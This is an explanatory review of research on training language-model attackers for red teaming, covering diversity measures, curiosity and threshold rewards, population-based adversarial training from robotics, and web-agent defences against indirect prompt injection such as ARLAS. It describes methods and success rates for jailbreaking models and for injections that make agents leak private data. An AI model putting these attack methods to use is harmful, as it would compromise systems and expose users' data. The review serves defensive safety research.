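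In practice, training can narrow the range of attacks an attacker writes even when two attacks are equally good, because the attacker learns only from the attacks it writes. Suppose it writes a common attack 10% of the time and a rare one 0.1% of the time, and both always work. If training samples attacks in groups of 16, the common attack appears in 81% of groups and the rare one in 1.6%. Training therefore raises the common attack's probability far more often, and because probabilities add up to one, each increase leaves less probability for all other attacks.

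*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites a general result that a policy becomes less random when the actions it already favors also receive above-average reward. Once every attempt in a group succeeds with the common attack, every advantage is zero and nothing moves the attacker away from that attack.

All this happens only while the attack keeps working. Ma and colleagues therefore attribute much of the problem to training against a fixed base network. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Their method, GRTS, trains both sides and rewards diversity.

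### Two measures of variety

Researchers usually measure variety by wording or meaning. For wording, they count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the attacker's other attacks as the references, so a higher score means more repetition. Some papers report one minus Self-BLEU, so that higher means more varied.

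Self-BLEU misses paraphrase. "Can I return this without a receipt?" and "Will you take it back if I lost the proof of purchase?" share almost no wording, but they test the same policy.

For meaning, an embedding model turns each text into a vector $\phi(x)$, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score for a set of $N$ attacks is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

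$$1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\big)$$

The average distance between attacks hides repetition if the repeated attacks are far apart. An attacker that writes only two sentences, 50 times each, has an average distance of about 0.51 if the two sentences' vectors are at right angles. An attacker that writes 100 different attacks, with every pair 0.4 apart, scores only 0.4.

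The distance between attacks' embeddings also mixes differences in subject with differences in method. Beutel and colleagues point to attacks that reuse one satirical template for very different crimes. The embeddings of these attacks can be some way apart because the crimes differ, even though a base network that learned to recognise the template could resist them all.

### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues turn both measures into rewards and add a bonus for randomness:

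$$-\lambda_1\sum_{n}\mathrm{SelfBLEU}(x,n)\;-\;\lambda_2\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{X}}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)\;-\;\lambda_3\log\pi_\phi(x)$$

The set $\mathcal{X}$ holds every attack the attacker has written so far in training. The Self-BLEU term lowers the reward for reusing old wording, and the cosine term does the same for old meanings. The last term, the entropy bonus, is larger for attacks the attacker was unlikely to write. Because $\mathcal{X}$ keeps growing, an attack that gets a large bonus the first time gets a smaller one when the attacker repeats it.

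In one experiment, the attacker added a few words to the start of a film review, and GPT-2 continued the text. The curious attacker drew about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning did, with much more variety. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also drew more toxic replies. Ordinary reinforcement learning apparently missed effective attacks because it stopped exploring too early.

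Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, increased variety, but far less than the novelty bonuses did. The entropy bonus by itself didn't reduce repeated wording at all. An attacker can choose at random from the same small set of attacks, and only comparing new attacks with past ones penalises that repetition. The Self-BLEU bonus improved variety on both measures, and all three bonuses together worked best.

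The curious attacker also found 196 prompts that led the chatbot Llama 2 to give replies the classifier labeled toxic. Llama 2's developer had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. Some of the 196 are probably classifier errors. In the published examples, the chatbot tells one user that college football is not a real activity and another that a child can't do anything for a parent, replies that are odd and unhelpful but hardly toxic.

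The weights on the bonuses are also hard to set. If they are too high, the attacker writes prompts that are new but don't work. The right values can also change with the base network. When Zhao and colleagues ran the curiosity method with its default weights against safety-trained Llama models, its success rate fell sharply.

### Varied goals and repeated attempts

Beutel and colleagues get variety from a language model rather than from the attacker. The model first lists a wide range of goals, and the attacker learns to achieve whichever goal it receives. Each goal has its own criterion. If the goal is to make the base network urge the user to exercise daily, they ask another language model whether the reply does this, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". An attack that achieves this goal gets no reward when the goal is a reply in the style of a pirate.

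One tactic could still serve every goal, so the attacker makes a series of attempts at each, five in training and ten in testing. It sees its earlier attempts and how they did, and it earns more if the new one uses a different style. To compare style apart from subject, the researchers take the embeddings of all the goals in the batch and remove from each attack's embedding the part that these can account for. If $P$ is the projection onto the goals' embeddings, the style embedding and the diversity reward for attempt $T$ are

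$$\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(x)=\phi(x)-P\,\phi(x),\qquad R_{\mathrm{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\cos\big(\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(x_t),\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(x_T)\big)$$

The maximum means that a new attempt has to differ from the most similar earlier one, so being different from the average isn't enough.

The full reward multiplies four factors:

$$R=R_{\mathrm{success}}\times R_{\mathrm{example}}\times R_{\mathrm{div}}\times R_{\mathrm{length}}$$

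$R_{\mathrm{example}}$ applies only to the first attempt and rewards staying close to the example attack in the prompt. Those examples vary with the goals, so this also prevents collapse. $R_{\mathrm{length}}$ penalises long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise raise its diversity score by padding them with arbitrary text. Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them means that a high success score can't make up for a lack of variety, since one factor near zero makes the whole product small.

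The jailbreak results against GPT-4 Turbo are averages over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. Both variety columns are average cosine distances:

| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
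| Generated goals, one attempt in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the reward based on style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Ordinary training reached a 96% success rate, but the attacker repeated itself almost completely. The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but it recovered most of the style variety. Results varied a lot between runs, especially with curiosity rewards, where the standard deviation of the success rate was 42 percentage points. Beutel and colleagues also report that the output of the attacker trained with curiosity rewards looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite its better scores.

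The generated goals helped less with jailbreaks than they appear to in the table. In these experiments, the success reward averaged the goal's own criterion with a general moderation score, and the attackers largely ignored the goal. The single-attempt attacker achieved its given goal 15% of the time, and the multi-attempt attackers did so only 3% of the time.

The design worked much better for indirect prompt injection, where the goal's criterion was the only measure of success. The trained attackers achieved 32% to 42% of their goals, compared with 2% for the prompted model, and overall variety was almost as high (0.20 to 0.21 against 0.23). They had trained on injections in web pages, but the test put the injections in the output of software functions.

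### Success as a threshold

A developer collecting attacks has little use for ever higher violation scores. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attack scoring 0.96 is barely more useful than one scoring 0.83, and the classifier may have ranked them wrongly anyway. DiveR-CT therefore asks only that the average score reach a threshold $\tau$ and maximises variety beyond that:

$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\big[B(x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big]\ge\tau$$

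In this formula, $B$ stands for the novelty and entropy bonuses together with the KL penalty. The training algorithm handles the constraint with an adjustable weight $\mu$:

$$\max_\phi\ \min_{\mu\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[B(x)+\mu\,\big(v(x,y)-\tau\big)\big]$$

While the attacker is below the threshold, $\mu$ grows and training gives more weight to success. Once the attacker is above it, $\mu$ shrinks and the emphasis shifts back to variety. A second constraint of the same kind keeps the text readable. Because $\mu$ adjusts automatically, developers can choose a success rate in advance. Thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 gave success rates of 87%, 69% and 49%.

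DiveR-CT also changes the novelty bonus. The curiosity method compares a new attack with the entire history, so each past attack counts for less as the history grows. With 10,000 past attacks, repeating one of them changes its average similarity to the history by at most 0.0002. An attacker that finds an unusual attack can therefore repeat it and keep nearly all of the bonus. DiveR-CT compares each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours, so 16 copies reduce the bonus to its minimum.

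At a success rate of about 87%, one minus Self-BLEU was 0.75 for DiveR-CT, 0.57 for curiosity rewards and 0.04 for ordinary reinforcement learning. At about 69%, DiveR-CT and curiosity rewards were closer, at 0.83 and 0.80. DiveR-CT's gains over curiosity rewards in average embedding distance were small throughout. At the higher success rate, for example, the distances were 0.38 and 0.36.

Average embedding distance can be misleading. When the researchers went back to comparing each attack with the full history, it rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but the set of attacks scored worse on their other three diversity measures. Average distance rose because this variant was trained on something close to it.

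Stopping at a threshold also seems to reduce overfitting to the judge. DiveR-CT kept more of its successes than other attackers with similar success rates in training when the attacks were scored by a second classifier not used in training.

### Taking away the reward for known attacks

If a known attack stops paying, the attacker has to find another. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025), from Korea University, does this in the most direct way with a technique called Defender. It blocks the reward for any prompt that the attacker has already discovered, which amounts to

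$$v'(x,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x \text{ is already on the list}\\ v(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The base network doesn't change. The size of this effect depends on what counts as the same prompt. If only an exact copy loses its reward, the attacker can regain the reward by changing one word.

Active Attacks withdraws the reward by training the base network. Yun and colleagues let the attacker train for a while and collect every prompt whose violation score passes a threshold. The base network is then instructed to refuse, writes a refusal to each collected prompt, and trains on the pairs. This training carries over to similar prompts, so it should lower the reward for those too. They then reset the attacker to its original weights, clear its memory of past attacks, and begin a new round. The variety of attacks stopped increasing after about five rounds.

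The attacker inside each round uses a GFlowNet, a method that trains a model to produce outputs in proportion to their reward instead of seeking the maximum. Its loss is

$$\big(\log\pi_\phi(x)+\log Z-\log R(x)\big)^2,\qquad R(x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(\bar v(x)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward. The loss is zero when each attack's probability equals its share of that total, which is the ideal strategy under the KL penalty given earlier. The attacker can also train on stored attacks and not only on fresh ones, which helps it to remember several kinds at once.

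Even so, a GFlowNet attacker facing a fixed base network still narrowed. Three published examples of its prompts all ask how to find out where someone lives. Its average embedding distance was fairly high all the same, so Yun and colleagues propose counting categories. A safety classifier sorts each prompt into a category, such as privacy or hate, and the score is how often two randomly chosen prompts fall into different categories:

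$$1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of prompts in category $c$. This measure takes no account of tactics or of harms that have no category, and it can flatter a narrow attacker. If stealing and killing were separate categories and the other questions were spread thinly over many more, the attacker in Ma and colleagues' example would score almost 0.65.

The researchers trained one copy of a base network on the GFlowNet's prompts and another on those from Active Attacks, then tested each copy against the other method's prompts. Active Attacks' prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the GFlowNet's succeeded 0.07% of the time. The paper's reported gain of more than 400 times is the ratio of these two rates, which were measured on differently trained copies, and it is large mostly because the second rate is so small. The more useful finding is that nearly a third of Active Attacks'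 prompts still worked after training on the GFlowNet's. The extra training of the base network added only 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes.

The collected prompts also helped other models. Yun and colleagues gathered 1,024 prompts by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used them to train nine others, with up to 70 billion parameters. The nine models resisted at least 97% of the attacks in the study, compared with 56% to 99.7% when trained on the GFlowNet's prompts. All these attacks came from methods the study compared, so the figures don't show how the models would do against a new kind of attacker. The study's six tests of general ability also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, which are a real risk when the training prompts include mild questions such as whether it is wrong to dislike someone.

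Updating the base network may not be enough by itself to stop the attacker from narrowing. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the updates delayed the narrowing, but the difference was gone by iteration 24. Active Attacks may have done better because it resets the attacker. An attacker that has already narrowed rarely writes other kinds of attack, so training has few of them to reward.

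### Pushing two attackers apart

The Korea University paper also proposes Teamplay, which trains two attackers at once and rewards them for differing. For attacker 1, the reward can be written as

$$v(x,y)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2\big)$$

This is the usual KL penalty with the opposite sign and the other attacker as the reference, so attacker 1 is rewarded for writing attacks that attacker 2 is unlikely to write. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* reports that Defender and Teamplay both made existing attackers more effective and more varied.

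The divergence measures how much the attackers differ from each other, not how varied each attacker's own attacks are. If each attacker repeated a single sentence, and the two sentences differed, the divergence would be very large even though there were only two attacks. Teamplay therefore needs something else to keep each attacker varied. The divergence also counts any difference in wording, so two attackers could earn the bonus by using the same tactic in different words.

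### Specialists that share out the styles

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives each attacker its own kinds of attack to cover. Quality-diversity search, a method from evolutionary computing, divides solutions into kinds and keeps the best of each, rather than looking for a single best solution. Here the kinds form a grid of 154 cells, which combines 14 risk categories, such as privacy or defamation, with 11 attack styles, such as role play, slang or false claims of authority.

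Four small attackers, each based on GPT-2, start with a random share of the styles. At every step an attacker receives a category $c$ and one of its styles $s$, and writes an attack to match. Its reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\,p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;v(x,y)\,\big]$$

The first two factors are the judges' probabilities that the reply falls into the requested category and that the attack has the requested style. An attack in the wrong style therefore gets little reward even if it works. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker in turn the unassigned style it writes most often. The program stores the highest-scoring attacks for each cell separately, and the attackers train on these about half the time.

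Against three base networks of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this filled 96% to 98% of the cells. A single GFlowNet attacker filled 74% to 80%, and ordinary reinforcement learning filled 58% to 68%. A cell counts as filled even if its best attack scores poorly, so the sum of the best scores over all cells is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B, that sum was 102 out of a possible 154, compared with 80 for the GFlowNet and 64 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

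The attackers had trained on the same style labels used to measure their variety, which could have inflated the result. But when a different language model relabelled the styles, the total fell only to 96 and the lead remained. The four attackers could also train in parallel, so a run took 48 hours instead of 112.

The grid measures differences that developers care about, which Self-BLEU and embedding distance don't do reliably. But someone has to list the styles in advance, and an attack in an unlisted style has no cell of its own and gets little reward. A novelty bonus, by contrast, can reward styles that nobody listed.

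It is also unclear how much the separate networks contribute. In tests on Gemma-2-9B, going from two attackers to eight raised the total score from 91 to 100 but the share of filled cells only from 96% to 98%. That comparison started at two attackers, so it doesn't show how well a single attacker would do with the same grid and reward.

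## Training against many attackers at once

A base network has to keep resisting old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. If it trains against one attacker at a time, each round can undo part of what it learned in the previous one. A mix of attackers keeps several kinds of attack in the training data at once.

### Why one attacker is not enough

Suppose attacker A disguises its instructions as error messages and attacker B disguises them as notes from a colleague. The base network can specialise against either of them or learn a broad defence. With made-up numbers, the share of attacks that succeed might be:

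| Base network's defence | Attacker A | Attacker B | Even mix of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised against A | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Specialised against B | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Broad | 25% | 30% | 27.5% |

If the base network trains against A alone, it learns to specialise against A, because this cuts A's success rate to 10%, compared with 25% under the broad defence. An attacker that can change its method then switches to B's and succeeds 70% of the time. Further training makes the network specialise against B, which cuts that rate to 20% but lets A's method succeed 60% of the time. The attacker switches back to A's method and the cycle repeats. The network never learns the broad defence, even though neither attacker can beat it more than 30% of the time.

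Against an even mix, the broad defence does much better, averaging 27.5% compared with 40%. It has the lowest average as long as A writes between about 22% and 73% of the attacks.

Always using the broad defence is also close to the best possible strategy in this game. At the Nash equilibrium, the attacker uses A's method two-ninths of the time, the base network uses the broad defence eight-ninths of the time and otherwise specialises against B, and 28.9% of attacks succeed. A network that always uses the broad defence does only about one percentage point worse.

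A mix helps only if the attackers differ, since training against two copies of attacker A would teach the network to specialise against A. A defence can also have a low average failure rate but a serious weakness against one attacker. If it let through 2% of A's attacks and 50% of attacker B's, it would average 26%, so training on an even mix would select it over a broader defence with a higher average.

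### RARL: one learned attacker

Robotics researchers trained controllers against a single learned attacker before they tried populations. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, a method in which an attacker learns to push a simulated robot off balance. The goal was to train controllers that would still work when reality differed from the simulator. Such a difference acts much like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves as if something were dragging on its feet. Practice against the most damaging forces should therefore prepare the controller for many such differences without anyone listing them.

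The robot's policy trains for several steps while the attacker stays fixed, and then the attacker trains while the policy stays fixed. The attacker's reward is the negative of the robot's. Pinto and colleagues choose where the attacker can push, such as on the foot of a one-legged robot called Hopper. They also limit how hard it can push, because a strong enough attacker would always stop the robot from doing its task.

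"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) reports results for 50 policies per task. The RARL policies generally handled changes in mass and friction better than policies trained without an attacker. With no disturbances, the best RARL policy scored higher on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, at 5,444 compared with 5,093 for training without an attacker. On Hopper, the best RARL policy scored slightly lower, at 3,590 compared with 3,614.

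*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that RARL can be unstable and fail to converge even on linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory.

### RAP: attackers with different starting points

Pinto and colleagues used a learned attacker because a robot could overfit to a fixed one. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that a robot can overfit to a single learned attacker too. In their example, a robot walks east while an attacker controls a wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north constantly and may fall over when the wind stops.

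Making the attacker's actions random hardly helps. Policies for robot control usually draw each action from a bell curve around some value. If the curve is narrow, the wind still comes from one side and the robot can lean against it, while a wide curve makes the wind keep changing direction, so it roughly cancels out. The robot doesn't learn in either case that a strong, steady wind could come from the left or the right. Training against two attackers, one blowing from each side, can teach it this if it doesn't know which one it will face.

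Their method, RAP, trains $n$ attackers at once with the objective

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{i\sim U(1,n)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r\big(s_t,\ a_t+\alpha\,\bar a_t^{\,i}\big)\Big]$$

At time $t$ the robot is in state $s_t$ and chooses the action $a_t$. Attacker $i$ adds its action $\bar a_t^{\,i}$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards a little less weight. $U(1,n)$ means that every attacker is equally likely to be selected.

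All the networks start from different random weights. At the start of each episode, the program draws one attacker to act alongside the robot until the episode ends. The robot learns from every episode, but each attacker learns only from the episodes it was drawn for. After each batch, PPO updates all the networks.

RAP does not reward attackers for differing from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights, noise in training, and the contest between the robot and its attackers to produce differences. The contest helps because a robot that adapts too closely to one attacker becomes vulnerable to another. If the robot has only one weakness, they expect all the attackers to end up alike.

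### What RAP achieved on robots

To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped attackers between separate training runs. Robots that had trained against one attacker did well against it but very badly against attackers from other runs. Robots that had trained against three did well against all of them. Weak attackers could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also tested the robots under altered physics. Each robot faced eight combinations of high and low friction on different body parts, with no attacker present. Ant is a four-legged robot, and the scores are average rewards over ten training runs:

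| Robot | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Randomised friction and mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three attackers led to higher scores than training against one, by 75% on Hopper, 7% on Half-Cheetah and 2% on Ant. The Hopper gain came mostly from five of the eight tests, where scores were about 2,100 to 2,200 with three attackers and about 1,150 to 1,200 with one. On the other three tests, scores were about 600 with three attackers and 500 with one.

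The last column shows domain randomisation, a standard alternative that uses no attacker. The designer picks a range of friction and mass values, and the robot trains on random draws from it. This gave the best results on Hopper and Ant but the worst on Half-Cheetah, where the robot learned to do well only at low friction. With a better range of friction values, domain randomisation did best on Half-Cheetah too, but RAP has the advantage that nobody needs to find the right range.

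Training Hopper against one attacker lowered its score by 7% on a separate set of tests, which varied the friction of all body parts together and the mass of the torso, although Pinto and colleagues had earlier reported clear benefits from a single attacker. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL benefited from its carefully chosen points of attack, whereas the attacker in RAP adds to the robot's own actions.

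### The cost of splitting experience

Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of experience constant, so each extra attacker left less practice for the others. In a training batch of 100,000 time steps, each attacker got about 33,000 on average when there were three and about 9,000 when there were eleven. On Hopper, the test score rose as the number of attackers increased to three, then tended to fall. The researchers think attackers with too little practice stay weak and the robot learns to exploit their mistakes, but they did not test this explanation directly. Five attackers did better than three on Half-Cheetah, so the best number depends on the task.

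Their networks were small enough to run together, so adding attackers didn't increase the running time, but more than eleven attackers didn't fit in memory. A language-model attacker can have billions of weights, so each additional one takes a lot of computation. Each one also needs enough attempts of its own to get its first successes.

### Why a population should help at all

Taken literally, RAP's objective gives no reason to use more than one attacker. For any fixed robot policy, all $n$ attackers have the same best response, and if they all found it, their average result would equal that of a single attacker.

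In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) prove the same equivalence for an objective that counts only the most damaging attacker. They conclude that the benefit of a population must come from the training process. A single attacker can get stuck on a mediocre strategy, while several with different starting points are more likely to include a strong attacker.

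Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a population may instead approximate the random mix of strategies that a Nash equilibrium can require, such as a mix of a steady north wind and a steady south wind. They say they have no compelling theory of why RAP works. They also ask whether one attacker would do just as well if it received a random number that it could use to choose a strategy.

### Adversarial herding: training on the worst few

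Averaging over all attackers can hide a weakness, as the 2% and 50% defence showed. Dong and colleagues therefore average over only the $k$ attackers that hurt the robot most:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in W_k(\theta)} R(\theta,\phi_i)$$

$R(\theta,\phi_i)$ is the robot's expected reward against attacker $i$, and $W_k(\theta)$ is the set of $k$ attackers against which that reward is lowest. Setting $k$ equal to the population size $m$ gives RAP, and setting it to 1 gives pure worst-case training. In the earlier example with two attackers, the uneven defence would score 50% under $k=1$ and the broad defence 30%, so training would favour the broad one.

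Dong and colleagues don't recommend $k=1$, because the worst attacker may have found a situation that would never occur in reality. With language models, the most successful attacker may have learned to exploit the judge, and averaging over several attackers limits its influence.

In each round, the algorithm measures the robot's reward against every attacker and updates only the $k$ attackers against which the robot scores lowest. It then measures again and trains the robot against the $k$ attackers that now give it the lowest reward. In a test on Hopper, updating every attacker gave much worse results.

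For their hardest test, the researchers froze each finished policy and trained new attackers against it, using ten random seeds. On a normalised scale, herding scored 0.84 on Hopper, compared with 0.70 for RAP and 0.54 for RARL. In the same order, the scores were 0.52, 0.24 and 0.19 on Half-Cheetah, and 0.68, 0.34 and 0.34 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Some of these scores vary a lot; RAP's 0.24 on Half-Cheetah, for example, has a spread of ±0.36.

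RAP also scored only 0.43 on Walker2d without any disturbance, while a policy trained with no attacker scored 0.85. So training against a population of attackers can make a controller worse at its ordinary task without making it more robust than training against a single attacker would.

Dong and colleagues also argue that a modest number of attackers can approximate the worst case if they differ enough. Their main theorem doesn't establish this, because it gives a minimum size for such a set of attackers, while the argument needs a maximum.

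### From robots to language models

Vinitsky and colleagues' argument about wind doesn't carry over directly to language models. A language-model attacker can write A's kind of attack half the time and B's the other half, which a bell-curve policy can't do, so one attacker could supply the whole mix. Wallace and colleagues similarly say of GPT-Red that a diverse enough attacker removes the need for many specialised ones. But reinforcement learning tends to narrow an attacker to a few attacks.

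The base network is a language model that reads the attack before it responds, so it could in principle resist A and B equally well. RAP's robots have no memory, so they can't work out which attacker they are facing. The main danger for the base network is forgetting, because training it to resist one attack can make it worse at resisting another that no longer appears in the data.

A population of language-model attackers also needs a different source of variety from RAP's, whose attackers start from unrelated random weights. Language-model attackers usually start from the same pretrained model. One solution is to get variety from the way a single attacker changes during training.

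### ARLAS: keeping every earlier attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*. Their method, ARLAS, which comes mainly from Google, trains a web agent to resist indirect prompt injection. The agent does tasks such as booking a flight on simulated web pages, and its prompt contains invented private data about the user, including a password. At each step, the attacker reads the page and adds an injection to it, and the agent then chooses an action, such as clicking a button or filling in a field. The attacker wins if the agent enters any of the private data. An episode lasts at most five steps.

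Both models start with imitation learning. Larger models from the same families play 10,000 episodes, and each smaller model trains on the episodes that its own side won. Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows, with these rewards at the end of an episode:

| How the episode ends | Attacker | Base network | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private data | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 | 0 |
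| The agent fails the task or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Both sides lose 1 point when a task fails, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues call it that. This penalty makes sense because it keeps the attacker from gaining by merely confusing the agent, and the agent from winning by doing nothing.

One drawback is that the base network is penalized equally for a leak and an ordinary failure, so its reward depends only on whether it completes the task. It learns to avoid leaks because a leak ends the episode before the task is done. If it would have failed the task anyway, a leak adds no penalty.

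Wang and colleagues use a population of attackers to prevent forgetting and cycling. ARLAS builds this population by saving the attacker at every iteration. Each of the base network's training episodes uses an attacker drawn at random from all the saved versions, including the newest. The attacker trains against only the newest base network, so it gets no reward for attacks that work only on outdated versions.

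This avoids the main drawback of RAP. Only one attacker learns at a time, so it doesn't have to share training episodes with others. The base network still divides its episodes among attackers, and equal sampling favors the oldest ones because they have been in the pool longest. Over 15 iterations, the base network trains for about 3.3 iterations' worth of episodes against the first saved attacker and about 0.07 against the last, a fiftyfold difference. It therefore trains least against the newest attackers, which are also the strongest.

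### Results for Gemma

Wang and colleagues tested two base networks on web tasks that were not in the training data and averaged the results over three random seeds. Their attack success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent leaked private data.

The final attacker succeeded against the original Gemma 3 12B in 55% of episodes. That rate fell to 53% after imitation learning and to 45%, 42% and 37% after 5, 10 and 15 iterations of reinforcement learning. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 15% to 33% under the same attacks and from 38% to 56% without attacks, so the agent didn't become more resistant by giving up on its tasks.

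The attacker improved faster than the base network. When each version of the base network faced the attacker from the same stage, attack success rose from 22% after imitation learning to 24%, 31% and then 37% in later stages. An agent that leaks a password in more than a third of attacked episodes would be unsafe to deploy.

Wang and colleagues compared ARLAS with three other ways of training the same model. One is a variant of ARLAS that has no population and pairs the newest agent with the newest attacker. SPAG, adapted from a method for language games, also trains on the newest pair but learns from data collected beforehand. ART uses evolutionary prompt search and trains only the agent, not the attacking model. The web columns below give averages over four attackers, except that average task success also includes pages without an attack. AgentDojo is a separate test of prompt injection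 whose tasks and attacks differ from those in training.

| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Average attack success, web | Success of ARLAS's attacker, web | Average task success, web | Attack success, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 55% | 31% | 6.3% |
| Tasks only, no attacks | 19% | 48% | 44% | 8.0% |
| SPAG | 16% | 45% | 44% | 5.4% |
| ART | 15% | 39% | 47% | 6.5% |
| ARLAS without the population | 15% | 41% | 48% | 6.6% |
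| ARLAS | 12% | 34% | 48% | 5.4% |

ARLAS had the lowest average attack success rate on the web tasks, at 12%, compared with 15% when trained without the population. Its own attacker succeeded 34% of the time in this comparison, slightly less than the 37% in the test by stages. Without the population, training with a live attacker did no better than ART.

Attack success on AgentDojo fell only slightly, from 6.3% to 5.4%. SPAG, which has no population, also reached 5.4% and completed slightly more tasks (26.2% compared with 25.8%), so a population wasn't necessary on this test. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training against a population is critical for robustness and generalisation. Their variant without one did do worse, at 6.6%.

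### Results for Qwen

Training did not make Qwen3 14B more resistant to the final attacker. The attacker succeeded in 12% of episodes against the original network and 17% against the trained one, with standard errors of about 1 and 2 percentage points, so the trained network may have been slightly worse. On AgentDojo, attack success barely changed, going from 1.6% to 1.4%.

Wang and colleagues point out that the original Qwen already resisted most attacks. The reward rule may also have contributed. Because there were so few leaks, most of the original Qwen's losses came from ordinary task failures, and training mainly reduced those. Against the final attacker, the share of completed tasks rose from 30% to 38%.

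So ARLAS helped when the original network was weak and the attacker became strong. Neither was true with Qwen, and the base network had little to learn from a store of mostly unsuccessful attackers.

### How much of the gain comes from the population

The difference between 12% and 15% comes from two of the four attackers. The networks trained with and without the population did equally well against the original Gemma prompted to attack and against SPAG's attacker. ARLAS's own attacker succeeded 34% of the time against the network trained with the population and 41% of the time against the one trained without it. That comparison favors ARLAS, whose base network had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. The better evidence comes from the attacker trained without a population, which succeeded 6% of the time against the ARLAS network and 10% of the time against the network it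 had trained with.

It is unclear why ARLAS did better. Its network may have become more robust because it kept training against old attacks, or because it faced a much stronger attacker. The final ARLAS attacker succeeded 55% of the time against the original Gemma, compared with 11% for the attacker trained without a population. Researchers could separate these explanations by training one network against all saved versions of the stronger attacker and another against each new version in turn.

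Wang and colleagues also compared the methods using only the final version of each model, so their results don't show whether the variant without a population cycled or just learned less.

Their evidence on diversity has a similar limit. The average embedding distance between attacks rose during training, but they measured it over the attacks from all checkpoints up to that point. An attacker that moved from one narrow type of attack to another would also raise this average.

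*CoER* compares the options more directly, using Qwen3.5-9B as both attacker and base network on tasks with tools. In one version, both sides face only current opponents, apart from some fixed attack templates. In three others, half of the training episodes that include an attack use stored opponents. Attack success on the trained base network was 28.5% with no stored opponents, 28.0% when only the base network faced past attackers, as in ARLAS, 27.6% when only the attacker faced past base networks, and 26.4% when both faced past opponents.

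Using past attackers alone resulted in six fewer successful attacks in 1,187 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each version was also trained only once. The design isn't an exact replication of ARLAS, because it keeps at most four stored opponents per side and favors those that earn high rewards. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that storing past attackers makes a large difference by itself.

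Past attackers also did not make the live attacker much stronger in *CoER*. In cases where the attacker placed an injection, it succeeded against the original network 57.4% of the time with no stored opponents and 58.2% when the base network had also trained against past attackers. Letting the attacker practise against past base networks raised this to 63.1%, and using both kinds of stored opponent raised it to 65.7%. The jump from 11% to 55% in ARLAS may therefore have had another cause.

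Stored attackers also become somewhat less effective as the base network improves. In the first third of *CoER*'s training with both kinds of history, the current attacker succeeded slightly less often against the current base network than the stored attackers did. In the last third, its success rate was 7.6 percentage points higher than theirs.

The stored attackers proved more useful in a later stage of *CoER*. They attacked two stronger models, and the base network learned to imitate the episodes in which those models resisted the attack and finished the task. The attack success rate then fell to 0.25%, compared with 9.0% when the attacks came from fixed templates. This shows that learned attackers can produce better training examples than templates, but not how many attackers are needed.

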